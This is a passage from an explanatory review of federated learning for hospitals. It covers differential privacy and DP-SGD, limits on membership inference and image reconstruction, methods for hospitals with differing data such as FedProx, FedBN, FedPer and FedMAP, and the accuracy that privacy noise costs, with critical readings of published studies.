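At A the noise raises the total error by only about 5%. At C the noise is so large that the published rate would be negative about 15% of the time. The noise shrinks as $1/n$ but the sampling error only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the noise is larger than the sampling error at any hospital with fewer than about 1,000 patients. To get the same ratio of noise to sampling error as A, C would need a hundred times as many patients or an $\varepsilon$ roughly ten times as large.

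A small hospital like C therefore needs more noise for the same guarantee, because each of its patients is a larger part of the total and so is harder to hide. How sick C's patients are and how well it keeps its records make no difference.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

One patient can change a disease rate by only so much, but there is no such limit on a gradient. The standard way to train a network privately, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), imposes one. Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026), in *HIV-PrivFed*, set out the version they used to train a model of HIV risk across 13 European cities. Each site repeats these steps:

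1. It draws a random batch, in which each of its $n$ records has the same probability $q$ of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the length of $g_i$ is more than a fixed limit $C$, the site scales it down to length $C$:
$$\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$
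4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, and divides by the expected batch size:
$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{qn}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$
5. It uses $\tilde g$ to update the model and records how much of the privacy budget the step has spent.

The number $\sigma$, called the noise multiplier, controls how strong the protection is.

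The server worked out the 70-year-old patient's age by dividing one part of her gradient by another. Her gradient was −0.8 for the constant and −56 for the weight on age, so its length was about 56. Clipping with $C = 1$ shrinks the two entries to −0.014 and −1.00. Their ratio is still 70, so clipping alone does not hide her age. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ then shifts each entry by about 1 in either direction. This is so much larger than 0.014 that dividing the entries no longer reveals her age.

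Batch normalisation, which helped attackers reconstruct images, doesn't work with DP-SGD because it mixes the records in a batch, so a hospital can't isolate the effect of each record. Mohammadi and colleagues found that developers most often replace it with group normalisation, which rescales each record separately.

Each hospital in a federation can run these steps on its own computers, so that its update is already private when the hospital sends it. The guarantee then holds against the server and the other hospitals, as well as anyone who obtains the finished model. The server could add the noise instead, but the hospitals would then have to trust it with their unprotected updates or use secure aggregation to hide them from it.

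### Keeping account of many steps

Training a network can take thousands of steps, and each one uses some of the privacy budget. If each step has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, plain addition gives a total of 100 after 1,000 steps, which is no protection. But plain addition assumes that every step leaks as much as it could, which is very unlikely when the noise is fresh each time. Software therefore adds up the privacy loss on a different scale, called Rényi differential privacy, and converts the total back to an $\varepsilon$ at the end. Mohammadi and colleagues give an approximation in which the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the total after 1,000 steps is about 3.2.

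Choosing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss further, because an attacker doesn't know whether a given patient was in it. This multiplies the loss from each step by roughly $q$, the probability that the patient was in the batch.

Large hospitals gain more from this than small ones. With batches of 32, $q$ is 0.3% at A and 32% at C, and one pass through the data takes about 313 steps at A and about three at C. The total privacy loss over $T$ steps grows roughly with $q\sqrt{T}$, so if both hospitals use the same noise multiplier, C's $\varepsilon$ is about ten times as large as A's. In the HIV study, the smallest city, with 59 participants, had the weakest guarantee because each batch contained about half of them.

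The final $\varepsilon$ covers only what the software counted. Rahman and colleagues list several things they computed from participants' records but left out of the accounting, including the cut-off for calling someone high-risk, the weights given to positive and negative cases, and the choice of learning rate. Liu and colleagues note that trying $h$ settings and keeping the best can, in bad cases, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $h$. If the number of settings tried is random, $\varepsilon$ grows much more slowly. They add that nobody knows whether the choice of a setting leaks anything meaningful in practice.

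### One record, one patient or one hospital

The definition protects whatever differs between $D$ and $D'$. In DP-SGD as described above, that is one record, which is not necessarily one patient.

Suppose a patient has five X-rays in the training data, and the hospital protects each image with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Hiding the patient means hiding all five images, so the guarantee has to apply five times, which raises her $\varepsilon$ to 10. The standard bound on her $\delta$ grows exponentially with the number of images and reaches about 0.15. If the hospital knows which images are hers, it can avoid this by treating them as one example and clipping their combined gradient.

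A patient treated at two hospitals is harder to protect. If A trains with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and B with an $\varepsilon$ of 4, and both hold a record of hers, her total $\varepsilon$ is 5. Neither hospital would know this. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could look for shared patients with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. However, the search itself also reduces privacy.

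Differential privacy can also protect a whole hospital, so that nobody can tell from the model whether the hospital took part. $D$ and $D'$ then differ in all of that hospital's data, and the server clips each hospital's entire update before adding noise. This also protects every patient, however many records she has at that hospital.

With only a few hospitals, though, the noise is too large for the result to be useful. Suppose the server publishes the plain average of the disease rates at A, B and C, with noise added to hide each hospital's contribution. The formula is the same as before, except that $n$ is now the number of hospitals. The noise is 9.7/3, or about 320 percentage points, on a rate of 10%. Protecting whole participants makes more sense when they are phones, because a training round may involve thousands of them.

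### Letting each hospital set its own budget

Liu and colleagues propose that each hospital $k$ choose its own privacy budget $(\varepsilon_k,\delta_k)$ and use it to protect the individual records in its dataset. They argue that patients need the protection more than institutions do, and they also give practical reasons. Hospitals under different laws may need different levels of protection, but hiding a whole hospital usually requires the same level for all of them. Hospitals also tend to join every training round, so random selection can't reduce their privacy loss as it can for phones. And a hospital that adds its own noise doesn't have to trust the server.

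Record-level privacy budgets also change what a hospital gives up by joining. When the aim is to hide whole hospitals, a hospital can train alone without noise but has to accept noise if it takes part. With record-level budgets, the privacy loss comes from the steps a hospital takes on its own data. Sending the noisy result to others adds no further loss, so the total is the same whether the hospital trains alone or with others.

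This comparison assumes that the hospital would also add noise to its local-only model. Liu and colleagues assume that every final model must be private, which is sensible if the hospital plans to share or sell its model. But a hospital that keeps its model on its own computers might reasonably train it without noise, so joining would mean accepting noise it could have avoided.

They also assume that each person has at most one record in the whole federation. That may hold for pupils who each attend one school, but it often fails in medicine. Patients with chronic diseases have repeated scans, and a small hospital such as C may refer its hardest cases to a large one such as A. These patients, who are often the sickest, get less protection than either hospital's stated budget suggests.

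With separate budgets, a patient's protection depends on which hospital treated her, and she probably had no say in its choice of $\varepsilon$. Her protection also depends on that hospital adding its noise correctly. If it fails to do so, deliberately or by accident, she may have no real protection even though the hospital reports a small $\varepsilon$.

### What a budget means for membership inference

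An $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret by itself, but it limits how well any membership inference attack can do. One measure of an attack is its advantage, which is the share of members it correctly flags (TPR) minus the share of non-members it flags by mistake (FPR). Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove that

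$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The proof is short. Applied to the event that the attacker flags a record, and then to the event that he doesn't, the definition of differential privacy gives

$$(1-\text{TPR}) + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Adding the two gives $(1+e^{\varepsilon})(1-\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}) \ge 2(1-\delta)$, and rearranging gives the bound. It is tighter than earlier ones. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it allows an advantage of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the bound in *That which we call private* (2019).

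The table also shows the highest possible precision, meaning the share of flagged people who are members, when one candidate in ten is a member. It is $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+9)$ if we ignore $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 99.7% |

Jebreel and colleagues counted an attack as reliable only if its precision was at least 95% at these odds. Differential privacy makes that impossible when $\varepsilon$ is below about 5.1, but it rules out almost nothing when $\varepsilon$ is 8.

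*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) warns that advantage alone is an unreliable measure of leakage, and also limits the true-positive rate (TPR) at each false-positive rate (FPR). When the FPR is low, the TPR can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$. Without differential privacy, an attacker could correctly identify the unusual patient described earlier 84% of the time, with an FPR of 0.13%. With an $\varepsilon$ of 4 for her whole record, he could identify her at most 7% of the time at that FPR. So a budget that looks weak because it only limits advantage to 0.96 can still substantially protect the patients who need it most.

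These are limits on the best possible attack, and ordinary attacks usually do much worse. Humphries and colleagues note that an attacker in earlier experiments did reach the limits, but that attacker knew every training record except one and had only two candidates for the last.

The bound also assumes that members and non-members come from the same population, which is often untrue of hospitals. Suppose a model was trained only on data from hospital C, whose patients are mostly over 80. The model will probably do better on old patients, so an attacker can guess that an 85-year-old was in the data. This difference in performance comes from all of C's records together, but differential privacy limits only what each one adds. In the extreme case where all $n$ of a hospital's records are identical, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{n\varepsilon}$.

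Humphries and colleagues tested this on heart disease records from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California, with between 123 and 303 patients at each site. They trained a model on one site's patients and used patients from the other three as non-members. The attack had a clearly larger advantage than when they first shuffled the four datasets together, although it was not designed to use the differences between sites. The increase was smaller with 10,000 records from one region of Texas. When they artificially split census data into two very different clusters, the attack was close to perfect even with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

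Differential privacy guarantees that a patient's own record adds little to anyone's guess about whether that patient was in the data. Someone may still guess correctly even when the guarantee holds.

### Whether a very loose budget is worth having

*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) argues that values of $\varepsilon$ much larger than 8 can still be useful, even if an $\varepsilon$ of 8 hardly limits membership inference. According to the paper, patients probably care more about someone reconstructing their scans than about membership inference, and an attacker who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model. Reconstruction is also much harder, because the attacker has to recover a whole image instead of a single yes or no.

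They tested this on 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images (RadImageNet), 10,015 photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000) and 131 CT scans of the liver (MSD Liver). They calculated the highest possible reconstruction risk for two theoretical attackers. The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only needs to match it to the gradient. The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened.

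They also carried out a real attack, acting as a malicious server that controls the model's design and training settings. The server adds a layer at the front of the network and sets the batch size to one. It can then recover the image by dividing one part of the gradient by another, as in the example of the patient's age.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Limit, worst-case attacker | Limit, relaxed attacker | Images recovered by the real attack |
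|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 22% | 0.8% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 8 | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 20 | 74% | 27% | 0% |

Without differential privacy, the real attack recovered essentially every image. With an $\varepsilon$ of a billion, it recovered none from the skin and liver datasets, although both theoretical limits had reached 100% at that budget. The models lost almost no accuracy at such budgets, and Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

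The example of the 70-year-old patient shows why so little noise can be enough. After clipping, the entry for the constant in her gradient was −0.014. For the skin photographs, an $\varepsilon$ of a billion corresponded to a noise multiplier of 0.02 in the attack. Noise of that size is larger than the entry, so dividing by the noisy entry no longer gives her age.

But this explains only why one kind of attack fails. An attacker who obtained many noisy gradients from the same record might be able to average the noise away, and an $\varepsilon$ of a billion doesn't rule that out. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits and warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget. They also calculated $\varepsilon$ per image. Some patients contributed several images to RadImageNet, which doesn't record which images belong to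 the same patient, so protection per patient may be weaker.

Hospitals could also get much of the same protection against the malicious server in this test by checking the model's design and refusing tiny batches. Any hospital that inspected the model would notice the extra layer. With the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without noise. A little noise is still useful as a second defence, because it works even if nobody makes those checks.

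The assumption that attackers don't have the patient's scan is weaker between hospitals than elsewhere, because a partner hospital that has also treated her may well have a copy. It could then try membership inference. Knolle and colleagues found that such attacks can be almost certain to succeed on some patients, and the formal guarantee offers these patients practically no protection once $\varepsilon$ is in the billions.

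How loose a privacy budget can be therefore depends on what the hospitals need to hide. If a delirium model is trained on everyone admitted, learning that a patient was in the training data reveals little. The main danger is that an attacker could reconstruct the data, and even a very large $\varepsilon$ helps against the attacks known today. If a model is trained only on cancer patients, learning that someone was in the training data reveals that they had cancer. Those hospitals need an $\varepsilon$ of about 5 or less, counted per patient, to rule out a reliable membership attack. Groups of patients with one disease also tend to be small, so the hospitals that need the strictest budgets are often those where the added noise reduces accuracy most.

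## How accurate a shared model is when hospitals differ

Privacy noise can make a shared model less accurate, but so can differences in the hospitals' patients, equipment and labels. How much less accurate the shared model is depends on which model we compare it with.

### The choice of comparison

A hospital can tell whether joining is worthwhile by comparing the shared model with one trained only on its own data. Comparing the shared model with one trained on all the hospitals' pooled data shows how much accuracy is lost through federated training. A hospital that took no part in the training needs to know whether the model works on patients unlike those in the training data.

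Assessments of the same model's accuracy can differ. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used the Danish and Norwegian cancer registries to predict which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They trained one logistic regression on both registries by federated learning and one on each registry alone, then tested all three in both countries.

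| Model | AUROC, Danish patients | AUROC, Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Danish data only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian data only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

Neither country gained anything from federation for its own patients. Norway's own model scored higher at home than the federated one, although the confidence intervals largely overlap (0.777 to 0.827 against 0.763 to 0.816). The federated model's score differed least between the countries, by 0.014, and Wiqvist and colleagues conclude from this that federation makes the model more generalisable. But the Danish model's score differed by only 0.015, so anyone who wanted a generalisable model could have used that one instead.

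Two early projects with many hospitals reported much larger gains. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, in which 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The model's average AUROC was above 0.92, 16% better than the local-only models. At hospitals other than the one that trained the local model, its advantage was 38%. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) project, 71 sites with 6,314 patients trained a model to outline brain tumours. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that this model was 33% better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part a surgeon would target, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. The model trained on public scans was neither a local-only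 model nor a pooled one, so these percentages can't be compared with EXAM's.

Tests at outside hospitals are often small. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, also from 2021, describes a model trained by three Hong Kong hospitals and tested at four centres in mainland China and Germany. This is the right design for the question, but the seven centres had only 132 patients in total.

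A model trained on pooled records is not always a reliable baseline for judging a federated one. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a federated model trained across 10 sites had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.555 for the pooled model. With 50 sites, the federated model scored 0.597 and the pooled model 0.613. Splitting up the records adds no information, so when a federated model clearly beats a pooled one, usually the pooled one was badly tuned or the scores are noisy. In this study, the researchers trained for ten rounds and averaged three repetitions, and the scores were not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

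### Why training on unlike data pulls a shared model apart

Federated averaging can go wrong when hospitals take many training steps between averages. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* that when participants' data differ, more local training moves each participant's model towards the best model for its own data and away from the best model for everyone.

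Suppose hospitals D and E have equally many patients and train a model with a single parameter $w$. Their errors are

$$F_D(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad F_E(w) = \tfrac{9}{2}(w-1)^2 ,$$

so D would choose $w = 0$ and E would choose $w = 1$. E's error rises nine times as steeply, and the value with the lowest average error is 0.9. If the hospitals take small single steps between averages, they approach 0.9. If each trains until its error stops falling, D returns 0 and E returns 1, whatever value they started from. The server averages these to 0.5, and the next round gives 0.5 again. The average error is 0.625 there and 0.225 at 0.9, and no number of extra rounds will reduce it.

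This is called client drift, and hospitals can fix it by averaging more often. But better averaging can't remove the error that comes from sharing one model between two hospitals that need different ones. Even at 0.9, the best shared value, D has an error of 0.405, while its own model would have an error of 0.

Both problems look alike in real data, because the shared model scores worse than a model trained only on local data. But the remedies differ. FedProx limits drift, while FedBN, FedPer and FedMAP let the final model differ between hospitals.

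### FedProx: a penalty for straying

Li and colleagues proposed FedProx, in which each hospital $k$ minimises its error plus a penalty for moving away from the current shared model $w^t$:

$$\min_w\; F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2 .$$

The server then averages as before. With $\mu = 0$ there is no penalty. In the example, the shared value settles at 0.64 instead of 0.5 when $\mu$ is 1, and at 0.83 when $\mu$ is 9. The stronger penalty also slows training. Each round covers 70% of the remaining distance when $\mu$ is 1 but only 30% when it is 9.

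FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in the most heterogeneous of Li and colleagues' tests. Hospitals should expect a smaller gain because they seldom drop out in the middle of a round. FedProx was also designed for networks of devices that often fail to finish their share of the work, and part of its advantage comes from using their unfinished updates instead of discarding them.

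FedProx produces one model for all the hospitals however large $\mu$ is, so it can't bring the shared value past 0.9 or give D what it needs.

### FedBN: local normalisation layers

Hospitals' data sometimes differ only in how the same thing looks. Suppose healthy tissue has an average brightness of 100 on hospital D's scanner and 200 on E's, with standard deviations of 20 and 40, and that a tumour is one standard deviation brighter than average, which is 120 at D and 240 at E. If each hospital subtracts its own average and divides by its own standard deviation, a tumour comes out as 1 at both. If both hospitals instead use the mean of their two averages, 150, and of their two standard deviations, 30, D's tumours come out as −1 and E's healthy tissue as about 1.7, so the model would rate E's healthy tissue as more likely to be cancerous than D's tumours.

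Batch normalisation layers do this kind of rescaling inside a network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, let every hospital keep its own batch normalisation layers and average only the rest of the network. The method has nothing to tune, and it did better than federated averaging and FedProx on images of digits from several sources and on three real-world datasets. The paper also proves that training converges faster than with federated averaging, but only for a simplified two-layer network with one local step per round.

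In FedBN, each hospital does not share its batch normalisation layers, so the server also does not receive the batch statistics that help it reconstruct images. However, hospitals can't simply combine FedBN with DP-SGD, because DP-SGD can't be used with batch normalisation.

FedBN suits hospitals whose scanners differ, but it can do harm when their patients differ. If E's images are brighter because more of its patients are ill, rescaling them to D's average hides part of the evidence of illness. A hospital that joins later also has to set the normalization layers from its own images before it can use the model.

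### FedPer: a shared base with local heads

FedPer splits the network in two. The lower layers, or base, turn a record into a list of useful features, and the top layers, or head, turn the features into a prediction. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) sets out a round of training:

1. Each hospital downloads the shared base and attaches its own head.
2. It trains both together on its own patients.
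3. It sends back the base and keeps the head.
4. The server averages the bases, weighting each by the hospital's number of patients.

Unlike FedBN, this allows the same features to mean different things at different hospitals. A hospital where doctors diagnose delirium more readily can learn its own rule for turning features into a diagnosis, but only from its own patients. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) warns that personalised models easily overfit when the local dataset is small, and a hospital like C, with perhaps ten cases, has very little data to train a head on. A hospital outside the federation has no head.

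Whether local heads help seems to depend on how different the hospitals are. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They made artificial hospitals from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, and from synthetic records. In one test, the worst-off hospital scored 0.717 alone, 0.757 with federated averaging and 0.822 with FedPer, which uses local heads. In another, federated averaging and FedPer scored about the same, at 0.839 and 0.836. In a third, FedPer's average of 0.680 was no better than that of the local-only models.

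### FedMAP: a shared model as a prior

Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues (2024), in *FedMAP*, treat the shared model as a prior, meaning a starting belief about what a good model looks like, which each hospital revises in the light of its own data. In their first version, hospital $k$ looks for

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \phi(x_i;\theta)\big) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta-\gamma\rVert^2 ,$$

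where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on one patient, $\phi$ the model and $\gamma$ the shared parameters. This has the same form as FedProx with $\mu = 1/\sigma^2$. But under FedProx the hospitals use the average at the end, whereas under FedMAP each one keeps its own $\theta_k$. In the example, D would end up with a value between 0 and the shared one, and E with a value between the shared one and 1.

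A prior is most useful to a hospital with few patients, since its own data are a poor guide. Under Bayes' rule, the pull towards the shared model should be 100 times weaker at hospital A, with 10,000 patients, than at C, with 100. The formula above averages the error over patients without also dividing the penalty by the number of patients, so the pull is equally strong at both.

FedMAP also changes the server's weights. Instead of counting patients, the server gives more weight to a local model that fits its hospital's data well and stays close to the prior:

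$$\omega_k = P(Z_k\mid\theta_k)\,\rho_\gamma(\theta_k),$$

where $P(Z_k \mid \theta_k)$ is the probability that the model gives to the hospital's actual outcomes and $\rho_\gamma$ is the prior. The idea is to stop a large but unusual hospital from dominating. It needs some care, because this probability shrinks with every patient. If a model gives each outcome a probability of 0.9, the total is about $10^{-5}$ for 100 patients and $10^{-46}$ for 1,000, so unless the software corrects for size, the smallest hospital gets nearly all the weight. Good fit is also easier to achieve where the disease is rare, since predicting that everyone is healthy is nearly always right.

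A later version replaces the fixed penalty with one that a small neural network learns during training.

### A hospital and a blood service

*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest test of these methods, a real deployment linking Amsterdam University Medical Centre with NHS Blood and Transplant, the English blood service. The model predicted from a routine blood count whether someone's ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was below 15 micrograms per litre. Both sites used the same frozen encoder and trained only a small classifier together.

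The sites tested very different groups of people. Amsterdam's doctors order a ferritin test when they have a reason to, often for people who are already ill, while the blood service tested every donor in a trial. In Amsterdam, 2.8% of the training samples were iron-deficient, compared with 19.5% at the blood service. Among people without a deficiency, the median ferritin was 602 in Amsterdam and 39 among the donors. Inflammation raises ferritin, so a sick patient who lacks iron can still be above the cut-off, and the same label therefore means something different at each site.

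| Method | AUROC, Amsterdam | AUROC, blood service |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Federated averaging | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 |

With federated averaging, both sites did worse than they would have alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weighting by sample size, which favoured Amsterdam. The weighting can't fully explain the loss, because Amsterdam had only 1.4 times as many training samples and its score fell too. Drift probably contributed, since each site made ten passes through its data in every round. FedProx, which targets drift, recovered about three quarters of the loss in Amsterdam and under half of it at the blood service. Much of the remaining loss may come from real differences between the sites, which would explain why only the method that gave them separate models beat local training.

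However, the differences are small, and the researchers didn't test them for statistical significance. Their confidence interval for FedMAP in Amsterdam is less than 0.001 wide, which is implausibly narrow for a test set with about 1,600 iron-deficient samples. They also didn't try simpler kinds of personalisation, such as briefly retraining the shared model on each site's own data. FedMAP's gain may therefore come more from giving each site its own model than from the particular prior it uses.

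The results also depend on the measure used. Balanced accuracy averages the share of deficient people and the share of other people that a model classifies correctly. On this measure, the local-only model was the best in Amsterdam but the worst at the blood service.

### Which centres gained in the INTERVAL data

The donors came from INTERVAL, a trial of how often people can safely give blood. In March 2026, the same Cambridge group published *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about controlling access to federated learning networks, but it includes a simulation that divided the trial's data by donation centre. The simulation used 54,446 samples from 35,315 people at 25 centres, and the task was again to predict iron deficiency.

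Local-only models had an average AUROC of 0.845. FedMAP raised it to 0.872, the same as the pooled model, and 24 of the 25 centres improved. The exception had the best local-only model, at 0.898, and its score fell only slightly. Scores also varied less between centres, with the standard deviation falling from 0.029 to 0.020.

Centres that started lower gained more, with a correlation of −0.74 between a centre's local-only score and its improvement. This looks like strong evidence that federation helps the weak, but much of it is arithmetic. The improvement is the federated score minus the local one, so a centre whose local model turned out badly by chance will show a large improvement. If federated and local scores had nothing to do with each other, the correlation would be

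$$-\frac{0.029}{\sqrt{0.029^2+0.020^2}} \approx -0.82 .$$

The average gain of 0.027 and the smaller spread are better evidence, since neither depends on this effect.

Other studies do find that hospitals with less data gain more. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, trained models on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The large, statistically significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, found a similar pattern in 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Their federated models came close to the pooled one, but the pooled one was only modestly better than a model trained on all of one system's data. The advantage narrowed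 as a system's own data grew. For a hospital like A, the federated model may therefore not be worth joining for, even if it matches the pooled model.

The gain from federation also depends on the type of model. In Brazil, federation raised the average AUROC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for a logistic regression. A logistic regression has few parameters, so a small hospital can probably fit one reasonably well by itself. This may also partly explain why the Danish and Norwegian registries, which used logistic regression on national data, gained so little. A hospital should compare the federated model with the best model it can train alone, which may be much simpler. The INTERVAL study used the same neural network for federated and local training, so some of its gain could come from small centres training a network too large for their data.

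### A mortality model that served one ward badly

An average can also hide a participant for whom the shared model works poorly. Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, predicted deaths in hospital from MIMIC-IV. The database is best known for its intensive-care records, but the five "hospitals" in this study were care units of a single hospital and none was an intensive-care unit. Of the five methods he compared, FedProx did best, with an AUROC of 0.897, and federated averaging did worst, with 0.857. One FedProx model had these scores in the separate units:

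| Unit | Admissions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Department | 374,252 | 0.902 |
| Medicine/Cardiology | 11,209 | 0.900 |
| Discharge Lounge | 49,386 | 0.876 |
| Medicine | 11,167 | 0.809 |

(The fifth unit, Labor & Delivery, had a single death in 20,337 admissions, so nobody could measure the model's accuracy there.)

The Medicine unit's test data contained about 75 deaths, so its AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, which isn't enough to explain the gap. Tertulino suggests that the Emergency Department, with 80% of the admissions, dominated the training. But Medicine/Cardiology was just as small as Medicine and did well, so small size alone doesn't explain the gap. Deaths on the Medicine ward may also be harder to predict. A local-only model for the ward would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

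The best pooled model scored 0.929, which suggests that federated training lowered the score by about 0.03. Some of that loss looks avoidable. Most of the federated units added artificial records of deaths to their training data because real ones were rare, but the best pooled model was trained without them. When Tertulino trained a pooled model with artificial records of deaths, it scored 0.886, lower than FedProx.

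The federated models may also have trained for too long. In one run, federated averaging scored 0.909 after the first round and 0.856 after the fiftieth, as one would expect if drift was building up. FedProx peaked at 0.917 around round 4 and finished at 0.898. If a validation set had been used to decide when to stop, the gap to the pooled model might have been nearer 0.01 than 0.03, and the difference between the two methods would have been smaller.

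### How far artificial hospitals resemble real ones

The results of a simulation depend largely on how researchers divide the data. In *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction*, Asad, Khan and colleagues (2026) sorted 293 patients from the Cleveland Clinic by age into four overlapping groups and treated each group as a hospital. The shared model, trained with FedProx, reached an accuracy of 85.00%, compared with 83.33% for a model trained on the pooled data and an average of 78.45% for models trained on one group alone. The paper describes these results as directly transferable to hospitals.

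That is too optimistic, because the advantage over pooling may come down to one patient. Accuracies of 85.00% and 83.33% correspond to 51 and 50 correct answers out of 60, and 60 is about a fifth of the study's patients. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, ranging from 44 to 95 patients in the text and from 98 to 242 in a table.

The collection they used also includes real patients from Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach. They left these patients out because important measurements, such as cholesterol, were missing for 40% to 95% of them. But missing measurements are one of the differences that real hospitals have to cope with. When researchers split one hospital's records into groups, all the groups share the same laboratory, equipment and way of recording a diagnosis.

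Artificially dividing a dataset can also make simulated hospitals differ more than real ones do. Li and colleagues note in *FedBN* that most earlier work divided one dataset by label, which can leave a participant with almost no cases of a disease. A method designed for that problem may do little for hospitals that have similar patients but different scanners.

The INTERVAL simulation is more realistic because it divides the data by real donation centre, but all 25 centres belonged to one trial with one testing policy. When the blood service trained with an Amsterdam hospital that tested different people for different reasons, standard federated averaging gave both sites worse models than training alone. A simulation can show that a method works and roughly which differences it can handle, but a hospital can learn what it would gain only by comparing the shared model with its own model on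 its own patients.

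## How much accuracy differential privacy costs

The loss of accuracy from privacy noise ranges from almost nothing to a large part of the accuracy gained from training, and the privacy budget explains only some of that range.

### What medical studies have found

In their review of 74 studies, Mohammadi and colleagues found that models usually stayed close to their noise-free accuracy when ε was around 10 and often lost a lot when it was around 1. Some of the results they collected show how much the cost varies:

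| Data | Measure | No noise | Looser budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Close-up skin images (dermoscopy) | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
| Health records | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.68 (ε = 10) | 0.66 (ε = 1) |
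| Genomic data | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.92 (ε = 10) | 0.70 (ε = 1) |

The health-record study used differential privacy to generate artificial records, and the genomic study, which the review lists as tabular, added noise by a method other than DP-SGD. So neither study measures how much accuracy a hospital loses when it uses DP-SGD to train a prediction model on its own tabular data.

Differences of a few percentage points may mean little. In one study of tissue slides, accuracy was 82% without noise, 78% with an ε of 10 and 81% with an ε of 2.9. The stronger privacy at the lower ε probably didn't improve the model, so the runs may have differed in some other way or by chance.

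Few federated studies have tried several privacy budgets. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did so on COVID-19 images. At an ε of 1, two existing methods reached an accuracy of only 0.42 and 0.45, while the paper's own method reached 0.59. However, that method gives each image a separate budget, with more noise for images that are easier to reconstruct, so its ε of 1 is a different guarantee from the usual one, which covers every record equally.

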